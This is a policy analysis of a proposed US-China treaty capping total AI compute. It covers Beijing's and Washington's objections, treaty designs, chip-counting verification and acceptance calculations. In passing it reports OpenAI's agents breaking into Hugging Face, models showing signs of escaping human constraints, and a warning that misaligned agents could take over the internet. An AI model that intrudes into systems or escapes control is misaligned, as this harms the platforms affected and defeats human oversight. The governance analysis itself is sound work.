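Washington could also keep China below the ceiling without breaking the agreement by tightening its export controls. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. To protect its usable headroom, Beijing could ask for a clause that bars new controls on chips and tools during the build-up, or one that lowers the American ceiling if Washington imposes them.

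## What Beijing would gain and what it would object to

Clauses that protect China's headroom matter only if Beijing wants a cap in the first place. The argument that it should want one runs as follows:

1. The Chinese government fears AI that escapes human control, American superiority in AI, or both.
2. An equal ceiling would slow the United States years before it slowed China.
3. It would treat the two countries as equals.
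4. China could keep building in the meantime.
5. China would therefore gain safety, status and a better relative position, and would give up only the right to build past the ceiling.

Chinese sources support parts of this argument, although they mostly discuss slowdowns, safety rules and export controls rather than a ceiling on total compute.

### Fear of losing control

The best evidence for the first premise appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An author writing as Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential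 risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst".

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. In an extract on *Qiushi*'s website, Qing wants governments to set safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but also to leave industry room to experiment and let each country choose its own way of regulating. Cooperation should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. A limit on total compute would be among the most sensitive. In July, Zhong Yan made a similar argument on the same website after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treated loss of control as a growing concern and wanted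 faster governance, but firmly opposed refusing to develop AI.

Scientists who advise the government also put development first. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, was among the first influential Chinese scientists to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. As of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Yet he told a forum in Hong Kong (on December 2, according to Xinhua) that "Development is paramount". Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. That uncertainty is a problem for Gao's rule and a reason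 to limit compute, which governments can measure before anyone knows what a model will do.

Beijing also has more immediate worries about AI. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing fears people will use AI to tear society apart before any AI goes rogue. Several of Qing Yuan's examples fit this view, including faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems. A compute cap would do little to prevent these, because criminals can already carry them out with existing models.

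Still, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that some influential people in Chinese AI policy worry about the most advanced models and are interested in slowing their development. It describes the wider community as skeptical, which is different from opposed. The fear in the first premise is therefore real, but there is little sign that it is strong enough to make Beijing accept a limit on development.

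Beijing may fear American superiority less than the premise assumes. In a September essay for a Chinese reading society, Zhou Li wrote that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. One of Zhou's examples is Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison. Zhou also wrote that the AI industry now generally sees electricity, rather than chips, as the hard limit on expansion. That would favour China, whose grid is growing quickly. Such writing is partly meant to encourage readers at home, but if China's leaders believed it, they would see less need for a deal.

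### Who would slow down first

Chinese officials have attacked one American call for an AI slowdown but not others. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said safety might require slower development. Beijing made no official statement in response. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay that made a similar case but also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Within days, the foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

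The contrast suggests that Beijing objects more to preserving the American lead than to slowing down. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei also criticized the Communist Party, and Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the Party will always respond to an attack before a proposal. But in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts made the same complaint about Americans who oppose a slowdown, saying that both American camps wanted to contain China.

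The commentator Li Yuhua, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, called the proposed slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Amodei had compared a speed limit on frontier AI to the SALT talks, which Li took to mean that the United States could slow down a little for safety but would not let China close the gap. Li also expected American industry standards to become the international rules for the model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification that a joint slowdown might rely on.

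An equal ceiling would answer the first part of Li's complaint, since the United States would stop adding compute while China caught up, but not the second, because the parties would still need monitoring and verification.

### Equal with whom?

Chinese scholars value recognition from Washington. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets remarks by Scott Bessent in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China is a peer in AI. A treaty that set the same compute ceiling for both countries would put that recognition in writing.

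But official texts describe equality among all countries. Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also criticizes "small circles" that bypass the United Nations, and calls for a larger role for the UN and for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped set up in Shanghai in 2026. A cap negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone would look like one of these circles, so Beijing would probably want it to leave room for developing countries.

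Equal ceilings would also give China less compute per person. If both countries were capped at 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about one for every 17 people and China one for every 70. Beijing, which talks about fair development, could cite its larger population to ask for more than parity, just as Britain claimed a larger navy because it had a larger empire to defend.

### Inspection, self-reliance and chip controls

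Beijing's objection to inspection may be the hardest to meet. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also think that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, so the equal ceilings in SALT may not appeal to them as a precedent.

Beijing has already resisted much lighter foreign checks. The American rule on H200 exports requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a share of the revenue to go to the US government. The Fudan University scholars write that the rule raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting its terms could amount to recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Joint inspections under a treaty would be fairer, since Chinese inspectors would visit American data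 centers too, but they would also reveal more, including how many good chips Huawei can actually make.

Limits on what models can do would cause another problem, because most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that China would see pressure on its open models as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive. A cap on the number of chips could leave open models alone, but a limit on what models can do would have to cover them, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

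Many people in China also value self-reliance for its own sake. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* explains that this remark reminded people of the Opium Wars, and that many Chinese see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as national heroes. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. The Fudan scholars think China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers insecure.

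Even so, Chinese officials complain about export controls more than almost anything else in AI. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 AI dialogue in Geneva to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Critics expect Beijing to use new talks the same way, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that China has paid more attention to AI risk since then. In another extract from the *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan blames repeated rounds of export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

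More headroom would not make up for those controls, since China could not use it without more chips. If China could import 2 million H100-equivalents a year, it would gain 6 million in three years, about twice what slow-growing Chinese foundries could supply. Beijing would value chipmaking tools even more than chips, since they would help the industry it is trying to build.

### A limit that arrives with better chips

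A ceiling could also start to limit China just as its chip industry succeeded. In the middle supply case, where yearly supply starts at 2 million H100-equivalents and grows 1.5-fold each year, China would reach a ceiling of 20 million after about four years. By then it could add roughly 10 million a year but would need only about a third of that for replacements, and the ceiling would prevent it from using the rest at home.

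In the low case, China would reach the ceiling after almost nine years. Its chip supply would then be about 4 million a year, most of which would go to replacements. The ceiling therefore restricts China more if its chipmakers do well, which is what Beijing is planning for.

China could export the surplus if the treaty left other countries room to grow. That would fit Qing Yuan's call to supply developing countries with computing power. Beijing could also ask for a review of the ceiling after five years, though Washington could use the same review to demand an earlier end to its own standstill.

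### McGuire's argument and the opposite reading

McGuire doubts that Beijing would accept any of this. He thinks the Chinese government worries mainly about falling further behind the United States. It believes it can close a gap of about eight months, so he expects it to reject anything that meaningfully limits its ability to catch up. He also thinks it would have little reason to keep its promises unless it feared American reprisals. China, he adds, never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow reached their first nuclear agreements within nine months. He thinks Beijing would start to want limits on American AI if the American lead were wide and growing, and he recommends that Washington widen its lead.

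His argument works well against a freeze, but it can lead to the opposite conclusion about an equal ceiling. If Beijing rejects limits because they would stop it from catching up, a ceiling far above its holdings removes that reason. The Soviet Union likewise refused a freeze on MIRVed missiles while it had none and accepted equal ceilings once it could build them.

A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Let staying behind be worth 0 to Beijing, parity 1 and a lead over the United States 2. Let p be the chance that China catches up without a deal, and suppose that half the time it then goes on to take the lead. Racing is then worth 1.5p. With an equal ceiling, China reaches parity with probability r, but inspections cost it c. Beijing accepts if

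r − c > 1.5p.

If r is 0.7 and c is 0.1, Beijing accepts when it puts p, its chance of catching up alone, below 40%. A freeze makes r zero, so Beijing refuses it at any p. Headroom thus makes agreement possible, but McGuire is right that a confident China would still refuse. If Beijing also feared the race itself, expecting it to destroy 30% of what it hoped to gain, it would accept at any p below 57%. All these inputs are invented, and nobody outside the leadership knows what values Beijing would use.

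The answer also depends on what China is trying to catch up in. McGuire's eight-month gap is between models. The United States has perhaps ten times as much total compute as China, and China looks much less likely to close that gap without a deal. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about having the best model could reject a cap, while one who cared about running AI throughout the economy might find it attractive.

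The history of Chinese regulation gives some support to the more hopeful reading. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing has alternated between control and growth depending on how far behind it felt. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it relaxed its approach to help Chinese companies catch up. After DeepSeek's success, it was more confident and promised to create and improve AI laws. If China accepts restrictions more easily when it feels close to the frontier, widening the gap could make it less willing to accept them. But those were domestic rules, which Beijing can change at will, and a treaty with foreign inspectors would be much harder to accept.

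### Adoption and low cost

China would give up less under a cap if its companies cared more about using AI widely than about building the strongest model, and there is a good deal of evidence that many of them do. Zhou describes a Chinese strategy of efficient models that anyone can download, priced at a fraction of comparable American ones. The Fudan scholars think China could be first to deploy AI on a large scale even if it is not first to build the most powerful model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* quotes a Chinese expert as saying that the idea of artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most mental work, was not driving Party policy or investment.

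Some Chinese technology leaders have gone further. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites the chief engineer of China's internet regulator, who called large models overhyped, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, who said that building one foundation model after another was a huge waste. But Li said this in 2023, and Chinese laboratories have become more ambitious since. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

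Chinese companies may also focus on low cost partly because they have to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. If the companies build small, efficient models because they lack chips, they might become more interested in the frontier as they add chips under the ceiling.

Widespread use of AI also takes a lot of compute. A high limit on individual training runs would hardly affect a country that mainly wanted AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, but a limit on total chips could affect it badly, because those users need computing power all day. China's interest in adoption therefore makes a per-run limit less of a burden, but could make a limit on total chips more of one.

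### How the designs compare for Beijing

Ranked by how well they meet these objections, the main designs come out in roughly this order:

| Design | Foreign say over Chinese industry | Effect on Chinese chipmakers | Can China catch up in total compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal ceiling at the American level, with a ban on new chip controls | Inspectors count chips | Can expand for years | Yes |
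| 2. Phased convergence | Inspectors check before each step | Can expand on a timetable | Yes, unless Washington blocks a step |
| 3. Per-run limit of 10^27 operations | Inspectors check large training runs | None | Only if China outbuilds the United States |
| 4. Plan A | Joint control of new chips and shared decisions on algorithms | Can expand under joint control | Partly |
| 5. Equal percentage limit on growth | Inspectors count chips | Can expand up to the limit | No, if both grow at the limit |
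| 6. Ceiling that falls as algorithms improve | Inspectors count chips and assess algorithms | Must stop expanding within about a year | Yes, mostly through American cuts |
| 7. Freeze | Inspectors count chips | Can only replace old chips | No |

The first design only partly answers the objection to chip controls, because it would stop Washington from adding new controls but wouldn't lift existing ones. Plan A offers China more chips and American algorithms, but it gives foreigners the most influence over Chinese industry. A government that cared less about sovereignty would rank it higher. Beijing would rank the falling ceiling higher if it expected its own chip industry to do poorly, since that design would bring parity quickly, to America's disadvantage. In either case, the freeze would probably still rank last.

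### What would show real interest

Talks alone would show little about how seriously Beijing takes AI risk. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and suggests that the United States walk away if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls. He argues that a serious exchange soon reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander would look at who attends, since the Geneva talks failed partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials.

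The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September could be an early test. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in Hong Kong that they should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Such an agreement would require Beijing to share embarrassing information, but it would not commit China to anything on compute.

It would be more telling if Beijing explained its own figures. It could state whether its official computing total refers to 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which would remove a twofold uncertainty. It could then list its largest data centers by chip type and offer to let American inspectors visit one if Chinese inspectors could visit an American site. A government that only wanted to complain about export controls would have little reason to take these steps.

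Beijing's clearest statement would be a specific number for the compute ceiling, which would give Washington something to bargain over, as Brezhnev's proposed launcher ceilings did in 1974. Neither Qing Yuan's essay nor Gao's reported remarks in Hong Kong proposed one.

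## What Washington would give up and what it could get in return

Washington has not proposed a number either, and it has more to lose. Under a common ceiling of 36 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the United States has now, its ten-to-one lead over China would disappear over several years. The main American objection is that the United States would be giving up this lead in exchange for China's promise to stop at the same ceiling.

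### The president and the AI companies

When a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reported that he then argued on social media that China would benefit most from a slowdown. On September 26, just after Xi's state visit, he rejected working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). That position would rule out Plan A, which requires American companies to publish their methods.

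Trump's tone was softer in November. At the Shenzhen summit he still warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. But the next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted by jacquesthibs). In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, Ordoñez (2026) found few results from the trip. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a cap, and Trump has given no hint that he meant a cap.

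The heads of the largest AI companies are more open to slowing down. In September, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a coordinated slowdown (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. But some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. At the end of September, the White House instead got six companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press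 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The executives want AI to improve more slowly, but that doesn't mean they want a limit on chips. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. A company could support such a mechanism and still buy as many chips as it can get.

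Amodei's position is the most developed. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In November he repeated that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead.

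Estimates of the American lead in models run from six and a half to eight months. If American companies slowed down for a year or two while Chinese ones carried on at full speed, the lead would be gone before the slowdown ended. Amodei therefore needs China either to slow down too or to start from further behind. Export controls might put China further behind, but they are also the part of his proposal that Beijing objected to most.

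### The charge that slowing down is a gift to China

Some critics think even Amodei's plan gives away too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the race, either by owning the open model that everybody else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks the plan endangers both, and points out that users downloaded Qwen, an open Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

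Leavy has a point about open models, because Amodei's inspections and tests depend on somebody staying in charge of each model. But a ceiling on total chips would not stop an American company from publishing a model for anyone to download. The ceiling would threaten Leavy's other route to victory much more, because the United States would give up its advantage in the chips that companies use to search for better AI.

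McGuire has a strategy of his own. He describes three options for Washington:

- It could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then keeps its promises.
- It could tighten the controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, and negotiate from there.
- It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

He recommends the second option, maximum pressure. An equal ceiling with relief from chip controls is close to the first option, which he says would gamble American security on China's goodwill.

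His plan may be too slow. Even if Chinese AI stopped improving, an eight-month lead would take another 10 months to grow to 18 months, and 16 months to grow to 24. McGuire also says that models are doubling in capability every four months, which would make AI roughly 6 to 16 times as capable as it is now by the time serious talks began. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, maximum pressure would take longer to work than the world can safely wait. Someone who thinks the danger is many years away will find the delay much easier to accept.

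It is also unclear why a president would accept limits on American AI when the United States has a two-year lead. McGuire expects that by then China will want modest limits and have little leverage in the talks. He may be right about China, but his plan gives the United States no new reason to agree to limits.

### Friedman's dilemma

Friedman thinks the obstacle is more basic than timing. Even if Washington and Beijing both feared uncontrolled AI, they could still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the best research, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military.

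His main example is Plan A, which attracts Beijing by offering American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier at the end. These concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse. If negotiators removed them and kept a decisive American advantage, the deal would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment". Better inspections wouldn't make the terms acceptable, because they only show whether a country is complying with them.

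The dilemma is inescapable if each government cares only about its rank, because Washington then loses as much as Beijing gains from every step that brings China closer to parity. It is less severe if they care about different things. Under SALT, each superpower could still claim to be ahead in something. An AI deal could combine room for Chinese chips with Chinese concessions that Washington values more than Beijing does.

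China could agree to stop its companies from distilling American models, which McGuire counts among China's ways of stealing American technology. The United States might then keep its lead in models for longer while China caught up in compute. American companies would have to help enforce the agreement by watching for suspicious use of their models, and they would miss some of it. Washington would also get Chinese declarations and inspections in place of rough estimates. The two governments have an unfinished tariff deal, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), so China could also offer something on trade.

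Friedman is open to some cooperation but objects to reaching a grand bargain all at once. He would start with notifications, managed access to declared civilian data centers, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities, and export relief that depends on compliance. He wants concessions that each side can reverse, and laws that would survive a change of leadership.

### Why a leader might still accept

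The best answer to Friedman is that the United States may want slower progress more than it wants to keep its lead. If a government believes AI could escape control within a few years, its lead is little comfort, because the AI that escapes could be its own. This answer depends on how large the danger is, which Americans disagree about more than anything else in the debate. It also supports only caps that slow AI down, which a very high ceiling would not do.

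Another reply is that China would not race ahead if the United States slowed, because Chinese progress partly follows American progress. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview with Lindsay, the technology executive calls the belief that China would race ahead one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. His view is plausible for models, because of distillation, but a pause in American chip purchases would not slow Huawei's factories and might free some foreign supply for Chinese buyers. This is therefore a better argument for waiting periods and limits on research than for a cap on total chips.

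AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a third argument, that Washington cannot indefinitely keep China from getting more computing power. If the US lead will shrink anyway, a treaty that stops China at parity may be better than an open race in which China could pull ahead. The article adds that returns to scale diminish, so ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the performance.

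This argument is weak for the next few years. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States still has between 3 and 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use in 2030. Even a treaty that held China to half the American level would leave Washington with a smaller lead than any of those. The argument would be much stronger if China learned to mass-produce good chips, but by then Beijing would have less reason to sign. Diminishing returns make the lead worth less to the United States than its size suggests, but they also reduce what China would gain by closing it.

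### What inspectors could count

The value of China's promise depends on whether the United States could tell if China broke it. McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, says any agreement would be impossible to verify. That claim is too strong for a cap on chips. He also expects Beijing to comply under maximum pressure because it would fear detection by superior American AI, so he must think some cheating is detectable.

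Large sites are the easiest to detect. If China wanted to hide a million H100-equivalents and kept every site below 10,000, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, it would need more than 100 sites. Each would draw up to 21 megawatts if its chips used as much power as those at Horinger, for a total of about 2.1 gigawatts. That much electricity would be hard to hide in open country, but it is less than a tenth of China's existing data center capacity, much of which stands empty. Inspectors would therefore have to visit ordinary data centers, where the chips could be hidden, as well as declared AI sites.

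New chips are harder, and a cap with headroom allows a great many of them. Under a freeze, any new chip that doesn't replace an old one is a violation. Under a ceiling that China is still building toward, new chips are normal, and inspectors have to check that the declared total rises by the right amount:

new total = old total + chips made + chips imported − chips retired

A country could use any of these terms to hide chips. A factory that made 160,000 Ascend 910Cs could declare only 100,000 and blame a poor yield. The missing 60,000 would be equivalent to about 46,000 H100s. Counting wafers would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to count finished chips at the packaging plants, and perhaps the memory that goes into the chips. A country could also report working chips as scrap, but inspectors could insist on seeing each one destroyed.

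Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder than counting them. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. Each would also worry that the other was using inspections to spy. He notes that Plan A's own assessment of its verification methods lists core work as not started or not on track, although the scenario has those methods covering about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years. Counting chips requires less new technology, but it still requires access to factories and military sites that neither government has ever offered.

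### Hidden chips near parity

The same number of hidden chips is more dangerous to the United States late in the build-up than at the start. Suppose that the United States stops at 36 million H100-equivalents, that China hides 1 million at the beginning, and that for every 100 it adds openly, it hides 5 more:

| China's declared total | Hidden | Hidden total China would need to draw level | Actual US lead |
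|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million | 1.0 million | 32.4 million | 7.8 to 1 |
| 18 million | 1.7 million | 18 million | 1.8 to 1 |
| 32.4 million | 2.4 million | 3.6 million | 1.03 to 1 |
| 36 million | 2.6 million | 0 | China 7% ahead |

At the start, the United States would still be far ahead even if inspectors missed several million chips, but once the two countries declare equal compute, any hidden chip would put China in front. Opportunities to cheat would also increase as the industry grows, because inspectors would have more factories and shipments to watch.

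A 7% advantage in total compute would hardly matter by itself, but it would matter if the treaty also limited what countries do with their chips. If each country could use only 15% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, a country with 36 million H100-equivalents could use 5.4 million for that research. China could use all of its 2.6 million hidden H100-equivalents for it as well, which would raise its research compute by almost half. If the treaty strictly banned dangerous research, the hidden chips might be the only ones in the world used for it.

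Negotiators could leave a margin for error by stopping China at 33 million while the United States stayed at 36 million. In this example, cheating would then bring China's real total to about 35.5 million. China could add the last 3 million after several years of clean inspections. Until then, an honest China would have 92% of the American total, and Beijing would have to accept a treaty that justified this temporary inequality by distrust of China.

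### Getting a deal through American politics

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which New START obtained with 71 votes. A compute treaty would be harder to defend than New START, because nobody can say how many chips are enough.

The president could instead ask Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement of 1972. That takes a majority in each house, though Senate opponents can usually force a vote that needs 60. Henry Jackson amended the 1972 law to demand equality, and a senator today could similarly add a clause forbidding any ceiling that let China match the United States.

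A president can make a political commitment without a vote, but the next president can drop it the same way. The commitment also would not give the president power over private companies. Friedman notes that American data centers and laboratories are privately owned, that courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights, and that states influence energy supply and construction. A president could promise that the United States would stop at 36 million and have no legal power to enforce it, so even an informal deal would probably need Congress to pass a law.

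A standstill would hurt chipmakers and construction firms most, since their customers could buy only replacements. Companies that already owned large numbers of chips might do well, because a fixed supply would let them charge more for renting them out. Smaller AI developers would pay those higher prices. Some big cloud companies might therefore support a cap once it was unavoidable, but few companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to expand would ask for one.

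The public is more favourable to limits than the White House is. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their own community. A standstill would give many of them what they want. But the poll is poor evidence of support for parity with China, because someone can object to the noise and electricity bills from a data center next door and still want the United States to build it elsewhere.

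Party leaders in Congress have not gone far either. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said he wanted "some guardrails" but warned against losing the edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for action to slow development, and his party has since won the midterm elections. Neither proposed concrete steps at the time. Even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident.

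### Where the two sides' terms could overlap

The same rough calculation, applied to Washington as well as Beijing, shows when both governments could accept an equal ceiling. A lead is again worth 2, parity 1 and second place 0, and p is the chance that China catches up without a deal. Racing is then worth 1.5p to Beijing and 2 − 1.5p to Washington. If both expect the race to destroy a fraction d of the gains, both values shrink by that fraction.

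With r again China's chance of parity under the deal, and c the cost of inspections to each side, Washington accepts if

2 − r − c > (1 − d)(2 − 1.5p)

and Beijing accepts if

r − c > (1 − d) × 1.5p.

Adding the two conditions gives d > c. If the governments agree about the odds, a deal is possible only when the race is expected to do more damage than the inspections. With r at 0.7 and c at 0.1, the results are:

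| Expected loss from racing | Washington accepts if p is above | Beijing accepts if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 40% |
| 10% | 44% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 19% | 57% |
| 40% | 0% | 67% |

If the expected loss is zero, Friedman is right and no cap suits both countries. Above 10%, a range of caps suits both, and that range widens quickly as the expected loss rises. Trump seems to expect no loss, which puts him in the first row, since he has compared the warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change.

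The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows what could make a deal easier or harder to reach. Better inspections would let Washington accept a deal in more cases by reducing the risk that China would secretly pull ahead after reaching parity. At an expected loss of 30%, a one-in-five chance of that happening raises Washington's minimum for p from 19% to 32%. Overconfidence on both sides would reduce the number of cases in which both would accept. If Washington thought China had a 10% chance of catching up alone and Beijing thought it had 60%, both would accept only if they expected the race to destroy more than 35% of the gains.

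Both governments may also accept a deal that is less generous to China when an equal one would fail. Suppose both put p at 20% and the expected loss at 20%. Washington would reject a deal that gave China a 70% chance of parity, but both would accept one that gave it a 40% chance. So while the United States is far ahead, the terms most likely to suit both would make parity possible without making it nearly certain. A schedule with demanding inspections at every step would do that.

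The designs differ in what each capital would have to believe:

| Design | Washington could accept it if | Beijing could accept it if |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run limit of 10^27 operations | Its companies can advance without larger runs | Inspectors see only the largest training runs |
| Waiting periods at the frontier | Chinese progress slows along with American progress | They bind the leader first |
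| Equal percentage limit on growth | It values slower growth | It cares more about growth than rank |
| Phased convergence | It fears the race and trusts inspectors to catch cheating before each step | Washington cannot block steps at will |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | It fears the race and can tolerate errors near parity | Washington adds no new chip controls |
| Plan A | It will also share algorithms | It will accept joint control of new chips |
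| Freeze | It wants to stop the race while ahead | It fears the race more than lasting inferiority |
| Ceiling that falls with better algorithms | It will switch off most of its chips | It will stop expanding its chip industry |

Per-run limits and waiting periods require the least agreement about how dangerous AI is, because they don't change the ratio of American to Chinese total compute. For the same reason, they wouldn't help China catch up in total compute. Of the designs that would, phased convergence exposes Washington to the smallest risk at a time, because Washington can stop at any step. Beijing would still have to trust that a president who can stop the schedule over cheating won't invent a violation to gain an advantage.
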